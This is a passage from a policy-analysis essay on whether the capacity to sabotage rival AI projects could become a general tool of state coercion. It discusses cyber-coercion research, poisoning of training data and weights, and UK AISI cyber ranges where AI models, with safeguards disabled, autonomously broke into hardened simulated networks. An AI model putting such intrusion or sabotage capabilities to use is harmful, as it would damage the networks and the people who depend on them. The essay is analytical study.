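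One reader's proposal is weak evidence of what governments would do, and nothing suggests that Hendrycks and his coauthors agree with it. It is interesting because its well-meant reasoning would apply to many other policies. Almost any costly rule puts a country at some disadvantage against countries without it, so the argument for enforcing a tax through MAIM would work equally well for limits on pollution from data centers or labour standards in the factories that supply them.

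The tax also lies between the demands that MAIM's proponents make and the unrelated demands that worry their critics. Because the tax concerns profits from AI, a threat to AI projects would keep some of the built-in connection that Schelling describes. A government could go from demanding a halt to superintelligence, to demanding a tax on AI companies, to demanding changes in tax policy generally, without any single step looking like a break with the original purpose. How governments have used earlier tools is part of the evidence for whether they would take these steps.

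### From restraint to general coercion

One can infer from these papers that a state able to stop AI projects would go on to dictate other countries' tariffs or borders, but none of them argues this. The inference is more convincing for a dominant state than for several rivals in a standoff.

One argument is that enforcement would need to be unusually strong. Governments already use export controls, and they have attacked other countries' nuclear programs with missiles and computer code. Carlsmith expects restraining AI to require more elaborate and intrusive measures, because they would have to outweigh extreme commercial and geopolitical incentives, even for great powers. He expects "correspondingly unprecedented risks of abuse." A threat that can make a great power give up superintelligence, which it may regard as essential to its survival, might win smaller concessions easily.

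This does not quite follow, because a threat also has to be believable. A government may accept that its rival would risk war to prevent a superintelligence but doubt that the rival would risk war over fishing rights. This doubt matters much less if the state making the threat has little to fear from retaliation, as is true of the dominant country in Carlsmith's scenario.

The other argument is that a state with a monopoly on stopping AI projects could use that power to protect its monopoly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that future AI projects might use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software that even a well-resourced state could hardly break in. A country forbidden to build advanced AI would lack those defences. Most coercive tools weaken over time as their victims find ways around them. A blockaded country finds other suppliers, and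 a country threatened with missiles can build shelters. But a state enforcing limits on AI could forbid its victims one of the best defences against its own cyberattacks, and justify the ban as a safety rule. This seems the best reason to think the capacity could become a lasting means of rule.

But Carlsmith points out that unrestrained AI development may also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments. Restraint could give societies time to adopt AI in ways that preserve checks and balances. Even countries unconcerned about losing control of AI might join a restraint regime to stop one nation from seeking military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, giving the rules an expiry date, and requiring transparency. But he warns that a pause could make matters worse, because power can become more concentrated during it, whereas technical knowledge is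 less likely to deteriorate. He does not estimate the net effect.

His counterargument works well against the view that leaving AI alone would keep power dispersed, but it is a weaker defense of enforcement by one country. An expiry date might bind an international body, but a state with overwhelming military superiority could ignore it.

MAIM compares fairly well on this point. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in the fact that it could arise from the existing rivalry between several powers, with less need for control from above. But he thinks that at a glance it looks "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on countries being unable to develop effective defences against sabotage.

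Even a stable balance would protect only the states that were part of it. Smaller countries that could not retaliate would have to satisfy two enforcers, whose demands might conflict.

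## The case that threats to disable coerce poorly

Anyone who fears that a state could dictate terms by threatening other countries' AI projects assumes that such threats work. Many researchers who study cyber conflict doubt it. They accept that hackers can do serious damage, but they find that states have rarely won concessions by causing or threatening it. Most of them wrote before anyone proposed MAIM, and about power grids, banks and government networks, so applying their findings to AI data centers takes some inference. If the findings carry over, a government could build a large capacity to disable AI projects, do a lot of damage with it, and still win few concessions.

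### Why proving a capability can destroy it

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke imagines a foreign power that has broken into a Western country's communications and can switch off its mobile phones or military radios almost at will. If the intruder threatens to do so, the victim's leaders will suspect a bluff, so the intruder has to offer proof. But the proof shows the victim's engineers where to look. They can then close the hole or find another way to communicate, and the threat loses most of its force. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose."

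The problem is most acute for attacks that depend on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Other military capabilities survive exposure. Foreign governments learned that American stealth aircraft could evade radar but for a long time could do little about it, so the United States could use the aircraft to coerce without giving up much of their military value. Hanoi had recently been bombed, so Richard Nixon could likewise threaten to resume the bombing while keeping flight plans and electronic countermeasures secret. Missiles and drones aimed at data centers would also survive exposure, because a rival could not fix the vulnerability with a software patch. A government would therefore be most afraid to use most of the means of sabotage that it could safely reveal.

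Anonymity makes coercion harder, though people usually consider it an advantage of hacking. A victim can't give in to an attacker it can't identify, and it may receive demands from someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Gartzke asks, "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Covert attacks suit MAIM's own purpose much better than they suit wider coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that MAIM can work without attribution, but if the demand is for lower tariffs, the victim has to know who wants them lowered and believe that the same government controls the sabotage.

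Gartzke's other main argument is that most cyber damage is temporary. Engineers can usually restore a power grid or reopen an airport quickly and at modest cost, and conceding afterwards won't recover what the victim lost in the meantime. He concludes that cyberattacks matter politically when a state can follow them up with physical force, which makes them more useful to strong states against weak ones than the reverse. He allows an exception if attackers find a way to change the balance of power permanently. A race for superintelligence might be such a case, since losing six months could decide who gets there first. The victim would then have reason to fear even temporary damage, whatever the attacker was demanding.

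*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applied theories of coercion to cyber operations and likewise found that cyber power has limited coercive value by itself, though it is more useful in combination with a state's other instruments. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, lists the reasons sceptics usually give: cyber operations have trouble doing serious harm, they are too unpredictable to produce a chosen effect at a chosen time, and threatening to use them may make them ineffective.

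### When a target gives in

A simple model shows how these difficulties combine. Let c be the cost to the target of yielding, p the chance of an attack if it refuses, r the chance of an attack even if it yields, q the chance that an attack works, and h the harm from a successful one. A target that refuses can expect to lose pqh. A target that yields loses c for certain and can still expect to lose rqh. Yielding is better when c + rqh is smaller than pqh, which is the same as

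c < (p − r)qh

The right-hand side is what the threat is worth. In the following examples, all the numbers are invented and yielding always costs 10.

| Situation | p | r | q | h | Value of the threat | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat, reliable promise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | Yields |
| Attacker fears retaliation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | Refuses |
| Target doubts the promise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | Refuses |
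| Proof lets the target repair the flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | Refuses |
| Target can quickly undo the damage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | Refuses |

Because the terms are multiplied together, one weak term makes a threat weak even when the others are strong. In the third example, the attacker is as likely to strike a target that refuses as in the first, and the attack would do as much harm. But the target expects to be attacked almost as often if it gives in, so giving in reduces its risk very little.

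The formula also clarifies Rehman and colleagues' objection to MAIM, that halting an AI project is about as bad for a state as having it destroyed. That makes c roughly equal to h. Since neither p − r nor q can be greater than 1, the harm the state expects to avoid by conceding can then never exceed the harm of conceding, however credible the threat is. Smaller demands escape this objection. Lowering a tariff might hurt a government far less than losing its best data centers. But the target would have less reason to believe that the attacker would risk retaliation over a tariff. Smaller demands therefore lower both c and p, and whether the threat gets stronger or weaker depends on which falls faster.

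Real governments have further reasons to refuse. One that gives in may look weak at home and invite new demands, so it stands to lose more than the thing it concedes. These added losses are probably larger for demands unrelated to AI. A government can attribute a slowdown in its AI work to its own safety worries, but it would find a sudden change of mind about fishing rights harder to explain.

### Speed, intensity and control

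*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) explains why q and h tend to be low in cyber operations. It classes hacking as subversion, in which the attacker secretly gets into a system someone else designed and turns it against its owner. The attacker has to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, and stay unnoticed until the attack. This work limits the operation's speed, the intensity of its effects (their severity and the number of targets they reach), and the attacker's control over them.

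Improving a cyberattack's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the system, so it makes mistakes or gets caught. Reaching more machines increases the chance that one of their owners will notice. Careful preparation gives better control but takes time. Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was both intense and carefully calibrated, and it took five years to develop. It still spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it.

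To test the theory, Maschmeyer used forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people to examine five Russian operations against Ukraine: election interference, two attacks on the power grid, and two pieces of malicious code, NotPetya and BadRabbit. The conditions favoured Russia. Its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, many Ukrainian plants ran on Russian technology, and Sandworm, the military intelligence group he holds responsible for four of the operations, had seven years to improve. He found that none of the operations measurably advanced Russia's aims. For BadRabbit, the hackers reused most of NotPetya's code and tried to control its spread better. They took twelve months to prepare it, compared with six for NotPetya, and it hit only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

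Maschmeyer's study is better evidence about sabotage than about threats, because Russia never admitted the operations or stated a demand. Some observers took the grid attacks as a warning to NATO, while others thought Russia was reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability. Maschmeyer reasonably replies that a signal with so many interpretations is a poor one. But the attacks didn't test what would have happened if Russia had stated a demand. The five cases also didn't test his prediction that greater speed reduces intensity and control.

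Healey (2022) objected in Lawfare that the theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that subversive cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the constraints apply in any strategic setting, because all such operations rely on secret exploitation, and that these operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

If that answer is right, it counts more heavily against MAIM than against other uses of the same tools. A state that discovers a rival's intelligence recursion may have only months to act, and would want a fast, powerful and precise attack. A government with a trade grievance can spend years getting into foreign data centers and choose when to make its demand, though the longer it waits, the greater its risk of discovery.

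Maschmeyer also names two settings where cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile. One is competition between nuclear-armed peers who expect an eventual military confrontation, such as the United States and China. Conventional force would be too dangerous, and the side that thinks it is losing may accept poor control over an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, expects sabotage under roughly these conditions.

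### The record of cyber and nuclear threats

The most cited numbers come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of known cyber operations between rival states compiled by Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen. They classed each operation as disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic), espionage, or degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network), and recorded whether the target made a political concession. Their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* reported that all three types usually fail to win one. According to a critical review in Comment Central, the book found that operations succeeded in compelling the target in 5.7 percent of 192 episodes, or eleven.

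In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, Valeriano and Jensen reported on 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Again, only eleven appeared to have produced even a temporary concession, now 4 percent of the total. Most of these were long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. In all eleven, the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so the dataset contains no clear case in which hacking alone made a rival state give way.

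Valeriano and Jensen also describe operations much like the sabotage MAIM would involve. Under President Obama, the United States used cyber operations against North Korea's missile program, targeting the systems that control a missile before and during a test launch. The operations showed what the United States could do without escalating the conflict, but they did not stop North Korea from developing the weapons.

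The 4 percent is a share of operations, not of threats, and a threat that works may never lead to an operation. Many of the 272 operations were spying, with no demand attached. Degradation, the type most often meant to coerce, made up only about 15 percent. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that countless other operations remain secret, and a government that gave in to a threat would have strong reason to hide it. The review in Comment Central called the book's statement of its success rate misleading and criticized the research for relying on remote judgments instead of close observation. The data are good evidence that ordinary state hacking seldom wins concessions, but much weaker evidence about explicit threats to disable something valuable.

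The essay in War on the Rocks points out that coercion routinely fails whatever tool a state uses, so failures by hackers do not show that hacking is an unusually bad one. The gap between the cyber dataset's 4 percent and Downes's 35 percent for compellence is also weak evidence about which tools work better, because the studies he reviewed counted threats and demands, while the cyber dataset counts operations.

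Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann ran a better comparison in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). In a dataset of more than 200 militarized compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, states with nuclear weapons got their way no more often than states without them, even after Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the possibility that nuclear states choose harder disputes. This is a serious problem for the view that a capacity to do enormous damage gives a state general leverage. In the formula, nuclear weapons make h as large as it can be, but p is close to zero because hardly anyone believes that a state would use them over an ordinary dispute.

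A threat of sabotage is more credible than a threat of nuclear attack. A government might carry out a threat to disable a remote data center over a trade dispute, because the attack would kill few people or none and the government could deny involvement. So the nuclear record shows that destructive power is not enough to coerce, but it does not show that a smaller, more usable threat would fail too.

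Bombing campaigns also have a poor record, yet states keep mounting them. A Carnegie Endowment paper compares Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine to earlier attempts to break a country's will by bombing its power supply. Scholars have accumulated evidence that such bombing seldom works. The political scientist Robert Pape, whom the paper quotes, attributes its lasting appeal to bureaucratic interests and political pressure for cheap solutions. A government able to disable rival AI projects may feel the same pressure. Potential victims can therefore take only limited comfort from evidence that coercion fails, because the attempt would harm them anyway.

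### Ransomware

Ransomware is the main counterexample. Gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key, and many victims pay. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, paid one gang about $4.4 million. These gangs have no armies and usually hide their identities, so Gartzke's objections ought to apply fully to them.

Ransomware gangs avoid most of those objections by attacking first. The victim needs no proof, because its files are already unreadable, and learning how the gang got in won't unlock them. The harm also continues until the victim pays or rebuilds its systems, which is how the landlord in Schelling's example gets his tenant to leave. If we use invented numbers again, p and q are now both 1. If the victim sees a 20 percent chance that the key won't work, the threat is worth 80, compared with 25 in the best case in the table. A gang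 that wants future victims to pay also has a reason to supply working keys, so it can offer some assurance even though its members are anonymous.

Maschmeyer accepts in a note that ransomware is an exception to his trilemma but considers it barely relevant to competition between states. One reason to agree is that a company can pay a few million dollars privately, while a government that changes its trade policy under duress does so in public. Another is that a government can respond with police, sanctions and armed forces. Russia's two imitations of ransomware were also not serious attempts at extortion. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but had no way to reverse the encryption, so victims could not recover their data by paying.

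Still, the dismissal seems too quick for AI projects, though what follows is inference. Locking up a trained AI model would probably fail as extortion if its developers kept a separate copy. Locking up the systems that run a large data center might work better, because its owners would lose income every day until they rebuilt them. An intruder who had stolen a model could also threaten to publish it or give it to a competitor, and no backup or repair would help the victim. But the thief could never prove that it had deleted its own copy, so r would stay high. Of the three threats, reversibly disabling a data center is closest to what the gangs do, but Maschmeyer's research suggests that the degree of control it requires is hard to achieve.

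### Doubts specific to AI projects

Critics of MAIM raise several problems that come from AI itself. In an article, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone could recognize the forbidden act, see an attack coming and tell who launched it. The victim's ability to retaliate would survive, and its retaliation would almost certainly get through. Governments rarely lost control of the weapons, and both sides understood all of this. They conclude that AI fails the first three conditions and the last, because AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, a project may be hidden, attacks are hard to trace and few governments think in MAIM's terms. They are uncertain whether AI meets the other three.

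Perhaps the most common objection to MAIM is that it lacks clear red lines, and critics dispute whether an intelligence recursion could serve as one. This objection has little force when a state uses the same threat for other ends. Much of the critics' case is about whether a state can observe what its rival is doing with AI, but everybody can see whether a rival has lowered a tariff or withdrawn from an island. The threatener also sets the deadline, so it doesn't need to guess how close anyone is to superintelligence.

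Doubts about whether the attacks would work also apply to coercion. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, observes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over different sites and owners, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power before it spreads. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, the players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped them, even when players resorted to missiles.

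A quantitative model of missile strikes on AI computing power also supports this case. Even very extensive strikes caused a delay of roughly one to five years, and a slowdown of several years required hitting several dozen sites. New chips soon replace the old ones, better algorithms get more out of those that survive, and the victim's government can hand the remaining computing power to its leading company. An attacker could do more lasting damage by destroying the few factories that make advanced chips, but mainly if it struck years ahead, before it had much evidence of danger.

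The difference between delay and prevention is fundamental to MAIM. Abecassis argues that a state which believes superintelligence will bring lasting security or dominance won't be deterred by the prospect of getting it later. Other demands do not require prevention, so an attack that is too weak for deterrence by denial may still be strong enough to serve as punishment. For example, a two-year setback to a country's AI industry, with the lost revenue and military disadvantage that would follow, would be a serious punishment for refusing a modest concession.

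If the sceptics are right that threats against AI projects are weak, governments may respond by widening the targets instead of abandoning the threats. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But a state that can't yet see inside its rival's laboratories does not know which project to threaten, so Abecassis thinks it would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it, but adds that the threatening state might have no better option short of war. He also considers whether delay would be enough to deter, and concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment.

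Delaney weighs these considerations and estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage dynamics will slow AI by six months or more. He estimates the probability of each of the three steps assuming the earlier ones have happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are related. But the result is sensitive to the guesses. A commenter on the review put the three at 90, about 95 and 70 percent, which gives roughly 60 percent, but only for milder attacks. The commenter gave China about a 20 percent chance of going as far as direct strikes. Another commenter thought 70 percent was too high for the first step, since Chinese leaders would find it hard to believe that superintelligence threatened their rule.

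Delaney expects the United States to be more willing to back down if China offers to restrain its own AI work in return, because both sides would then be safer. A government demanding tariff cuts has no equivalent offer to make. He also notes that Washington might discount a Chinese threat because so many of Beijing's past "final warnings" came to little.

### If AI makes attacks cheap and repeatable

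Almost all the evidence dates from when people did the hacking, which was slow and expensive. As AI systems take over more of that work, some of the sceptics' findings will hold up better than others.

The "use and lose" problem looks the most exposed, because it assumes that an attacker has few ways in and can't easily find more. An attacker that could find new flaws in days could use one as a demonstration, let the victim repair it, and point out that others remain. The threat would then rest on a general ability, as it did with stealth aircraft, and demonstrating that ability would barely weaken it. A War on the Rocks essay on zero-days explores how states could coerce with them despite the need for secrecy, but concedes that most cyberattacks don't rely on zero-days at all. However, the victim would have AI too, and if its systems repaired flaws faster than the attacker's found them,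 q would fall instead.

The damage being temporary would also matter less. In the table, an attack whose effects the target could quickly undo was too small to matter (h = 20). Five such attacks would total 100, and a series of them could keep a data center unreliable for months, long enough for customers and investors to leave.

AI should weaken Maschmeyer's trade-offs but not remove them. It could shorten the months of study that slow operations, and he allows that it may improve control over attacks designed for scale. He also expects that simpler, more standardized industrial systems could make physical damage easier to cause at scale. An attacker would then get more speed, intensity and control for the same effort, but would still have to give up some of one to get more of another. A hasty attack by an AI system on machinery that neither it nor its operators fully understand could also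 go wrong on a much larger scale. That risk would especially worry a state trying to apply measured pressure to a nuclear-armed rival.

Fear of retaliation will probably persist more than the other limits on p, because it depends on what the victim can do after the attack rather than on the attack's cost. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding about nuclear threats therefore remains relevant, at least between great powers.

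The problem of assurance is worse when attacks take few resources. The threatener is then more likely to strike a target that refuses (p), but also more likely to strike one that has yielded (r), and the threat's value depends on the difference between the two. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the threat in the table would again be worth 5, although the target now faces near-certain attack if it refuses. If many governments and criminal groups have the same tools, the threatener can't guarantee the target's safety even if it means to keep its word, because somebody else may attack the day after the target complies. The target would then probably gain more by spending what the concession would have cost on defence.

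## Which tools would work on other targets

A government that had gathered the means to stop AI projects could also use them to threaten banks, ports or power grids, if they work on those targets. Transferability is the degree to which they work on targets other than AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe means ranging from reading researchers' messages to firing missiles, and some depend much more than others on the target being an AI project.

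A tool built for one target may not work on others, but the people who made it may still be able to apply their skills elsewhere. A plan of one data center's wiring is no help against a port, for example, but the analysts who pieced it together could study the port next. Any judgment about whether a capability would work on other targets therefore has to cover both the tool and the skills behind it.

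### The parts of disabling capacity

Hendrycks and colleagues do not sort their tools in this way, so the judgments below are inferences from how each one works.

| Component | Judgment | The finished tool | The skills behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on the target | Partly general | A record of who is building a model, where, and how far they have got helps only against that project | Intercepting messages and reading satellite images work against any organization |
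| Zero-days and access | General | A flaw in a common product works wherever people use the product; a foothold in one network usually works only there | Breaking into office networks is similar work everywhere |
| Insiders | Partly general | An employee can damage only what that employer controls | Bribery and extortion work on people in any job |
| Tampering with training | Specific to AI | Spoiled data or altered weights (the numbers a model learns) harm only machine-learning systems | Few other systems go through a comparable process |
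| Attacks on power and cooling | General | Many of the same power stations and types of control equipment serve hospitals, factories and homes | Knowledge of industrial equipment applies across industries |
| Chip-level controls | Specific to AI chips, but not to AI research | A control works only on chips that contain it, whatever their owners use them for | Designing one requires the chip maker's help and is of little use against other goods |
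| Missiles and drones | General | A missile can hit any fixed building in range | The same crews and planners can attack other buildings |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that to spy on most AI companies, "all that is necessary is a Slack or iPhone zero-day," meaning a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. Such a flaw would work on other targets too, because companies in every industry use Slack, a workplace messaging service, and trade negotiators carry iPhones. A government that found an iPhone flaw in order to read AI researchers' messages could also read the negotiators' messages and threaten to publish them.

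However, using a general tool against one target risks losing it against others. If an intrusion into a negotiator's phone is discovered, the manufacturer will repair the flaw for everyone, including the AI researchers. A government that sincerely feared a rival's superintelligence would therefore have reason to save its best flaws for that emergency and use lesser ones in a trade dispute. It would have less reason to hold back if it could easily find replacements.

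Tampering with training is the most specialized tool. Hendrycks and colleagues mention poisoning the data, corrupting the weights, and interfering with the software that handles faulty chips. They note that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage hard to detect. Tampering with a bank's ledger would show because the sums would not balance. The methods might work on other machine-learning systems, such as those that detect fraud or identify military targets. But they are poorly suited to coercion, even against AI projects, because a victim who does not know about the tampering feels no pressure, and one who learns of it can often return to an earlier saved version.

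Insiders at some companies could do damage well beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include chip factories among the places where insiders might tamper. Some chip makers also make chips for phones and cars, so a saboteur there could spoil those too. An insider at a cloud company, which rents computing to thousands of other firms, could harm customers who have nothing to do with AI research.

Whether chip-level controls would work on other targets depends on what they can do. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI chips to carry firmware, or built-in software, that reports their location, mainly so that governments can catch smugglers. A location report does not stop a chip, though it would help someone decide where to strike. If a later version let an outside party switch chips off, that party could use it in any dispute, because the chips that train a new model can also analyse hospital scans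 and the switch would stop both.

Missiles work just as well on other targets, but the great powers already have them, so preparing to strike data centers would mostly lengthen a target list. The ability to tamper with AI training would be newer, but it has little use against anything else. A build-up for MAIM would probably add most to general coercive power through hacking teams, their stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities and their access to large networks. These are useful against almost any target, and a government can expand them quickly.

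Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame technical subproblem" in AI security, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They class surveilling rival projects and agreeing on escalation thresholds as "wicked" problems, which have no final solution. If they are right, a government could have the cyberweapons ready long before it had decided when to use them.

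### What current AI models add

Much of the work of hacking is learning how an unfamiliar network works. The best recent evidence that AI can do this is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy was the hardest. It had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in.

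The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). It has separate zones for corporate business, network management and research, with encrypted or signed traffic between machines and software that monitors for intruders. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research zone.

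Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

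How the models worked matters as much for transferability as how often they succeeded. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A hacker who can invent tools during an attack can do so on any network, rather than being limited to networks that a finished tool fits. The task also did not depend on the company's line of business, so with the machines renamed, the same exercise could represent a break-in at a drug maker or an AI developer.

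AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This caveat may matter less for sabotage by states than some of AISI's others, because a government might avoid the safeguards by training its own model, stealing one or getting a company's cooperation.

The absence of active defenders is more serious. The range had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a network that people are watching. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage the designers had meant to test. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

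Other differences from real networks could help or hinder an attacker. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own premises, while most organizations now rely on cloud services, which may be harder to break into. It also has no real users, who make mistakes, and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in real networks and often has known flaws. AISI expected that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

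The goal was also narrower than sabotage. An intruder with administrative control can read files and change settings, but still has to work out how to stop the machinery without doing more damage than intended. A successful break-in therefore raises the chance that an attack works (q in the formula for the value of a threat), but doesn't show that the attacker can control its effects. This result weakens Maschmeyer's doubts about speed more than his doubts about control.

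### Whether skill on one network carries over

The twenty-three successes on Zero Energy are good evidence about performance on that network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs there. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that only about 5 percent of the time, so Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is probably higher. But every run used the same network, and repeating them cannot show how the model would do on a different one.

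Earlier tests suggest that skill carries over between very different kinds of equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The same version completed Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Similar systems run power stations and cooling plants, so one model had the skills for both an office break-in and an attack on machinery. Ten attempts at each are too few to say how much harder the industrial network was.

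More than one company's models have this ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, and AISI concluded that recent gains were not limited to a single model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38 percent), a large improvement over the 34 (15 percent) that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved, but still failed most of them.

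GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, a perfect score on familiar software is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar software, which a state would face whenever it changed targets.

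OpenAI's own danger threshold for hacking is based on the assumption that skill can carry over to other targets. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Neither criterion refers to AI companies. AISI considered its results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models had reached this level.

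How widely a tool can be reused also depends on how well its first target was defended. Tools that could get a government into a heavily guarded AI laboratory could probably get it into most hospitals and town halls. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organizations with weaker security than their peers and proposes ways for governments to help them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organizations exposed to AI that can find long-standing weaknesses, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

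The proponents of MAIM, however, describe security at most AI companies as lax. Tools that work on those companies might not work on a bank or a defence ministry. If AI companies improve their security, their rivals will need better tools to still be able to threaten sabotage, and these will work on more targets outside AI. Competition over the security of AI projects could therefore produce more general weapons than a standoff between poorly defended laboratories would.

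A foothold in one company's network is useless in another's, but that limits an attacker less if an AI model can gain a new foothold in fifteen hours. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attempts on a thousand networks would require $168,000 in model usage. Most real networks will differ from Zero Energy, and many attempts would fail or set off alarms, but a government could afford those failures at that price.

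For the same reason, less of a government's power over other targets would come from MAIM. If a general-purpose model can do much of the work, states could acquire the skill without planning to disable an AI project. Such planning would still add information about particular targets, access kept open for months, and permission to use the model without safeguards.

### When others depend on the data center

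Even a tool that worked only on AI infrastructure could become a general instrument of coercion if enough of society came to depend on that infrastructure. The harm from an attack depends partly on what the data center is doing. If it is training a new model, the developer loses time and the public may notice nothing, but if it is running models for customers, they lose the service at once. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would have to go back to human readers, and it might no longer employ enough of them.

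Hendrycks and colleagues expect this dependence to grow. They argue that AI agents will come to rival a skilled workforce, so a nation's economic power will depend on how many AI chips it has and how capable its AI systems are. If so, threatening a nation's chips will increasingly resemble threatening to stop its people from working. The harm from a successful attack (h in the formula) would rise even if the attacker's tools did not improve.

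The proponents want to spare data centers that only run consumer services. Doing so would limit this harm, but the boundary is hard to maintain because a company can train a model on a group of chips one month and use them to serve customers the next. An attacker acting in March on intelligence that was accurate in January might therefore shut down a payment service.

Attacks in the Persian Gulf in 2026 showed what can happen when a data center that others rely on goes down. On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states (Fintech News, citing Reuters). On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS confirmed that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged the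 third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026).

Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Backup plans designed for the loss of one zone offered much less protection against the loss of two at once. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider as large as AWS.

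The effects spread quickly beyond AWS's own customers. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports that the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay had trouble, and that customers of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD could not reach the banks' contact centers normally. In a statement quoted by Reuters and carried in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, AWS said it expected recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage". Sceptics' objection that victims can quickly repair cyber damage therefore does not apply to these strikes.

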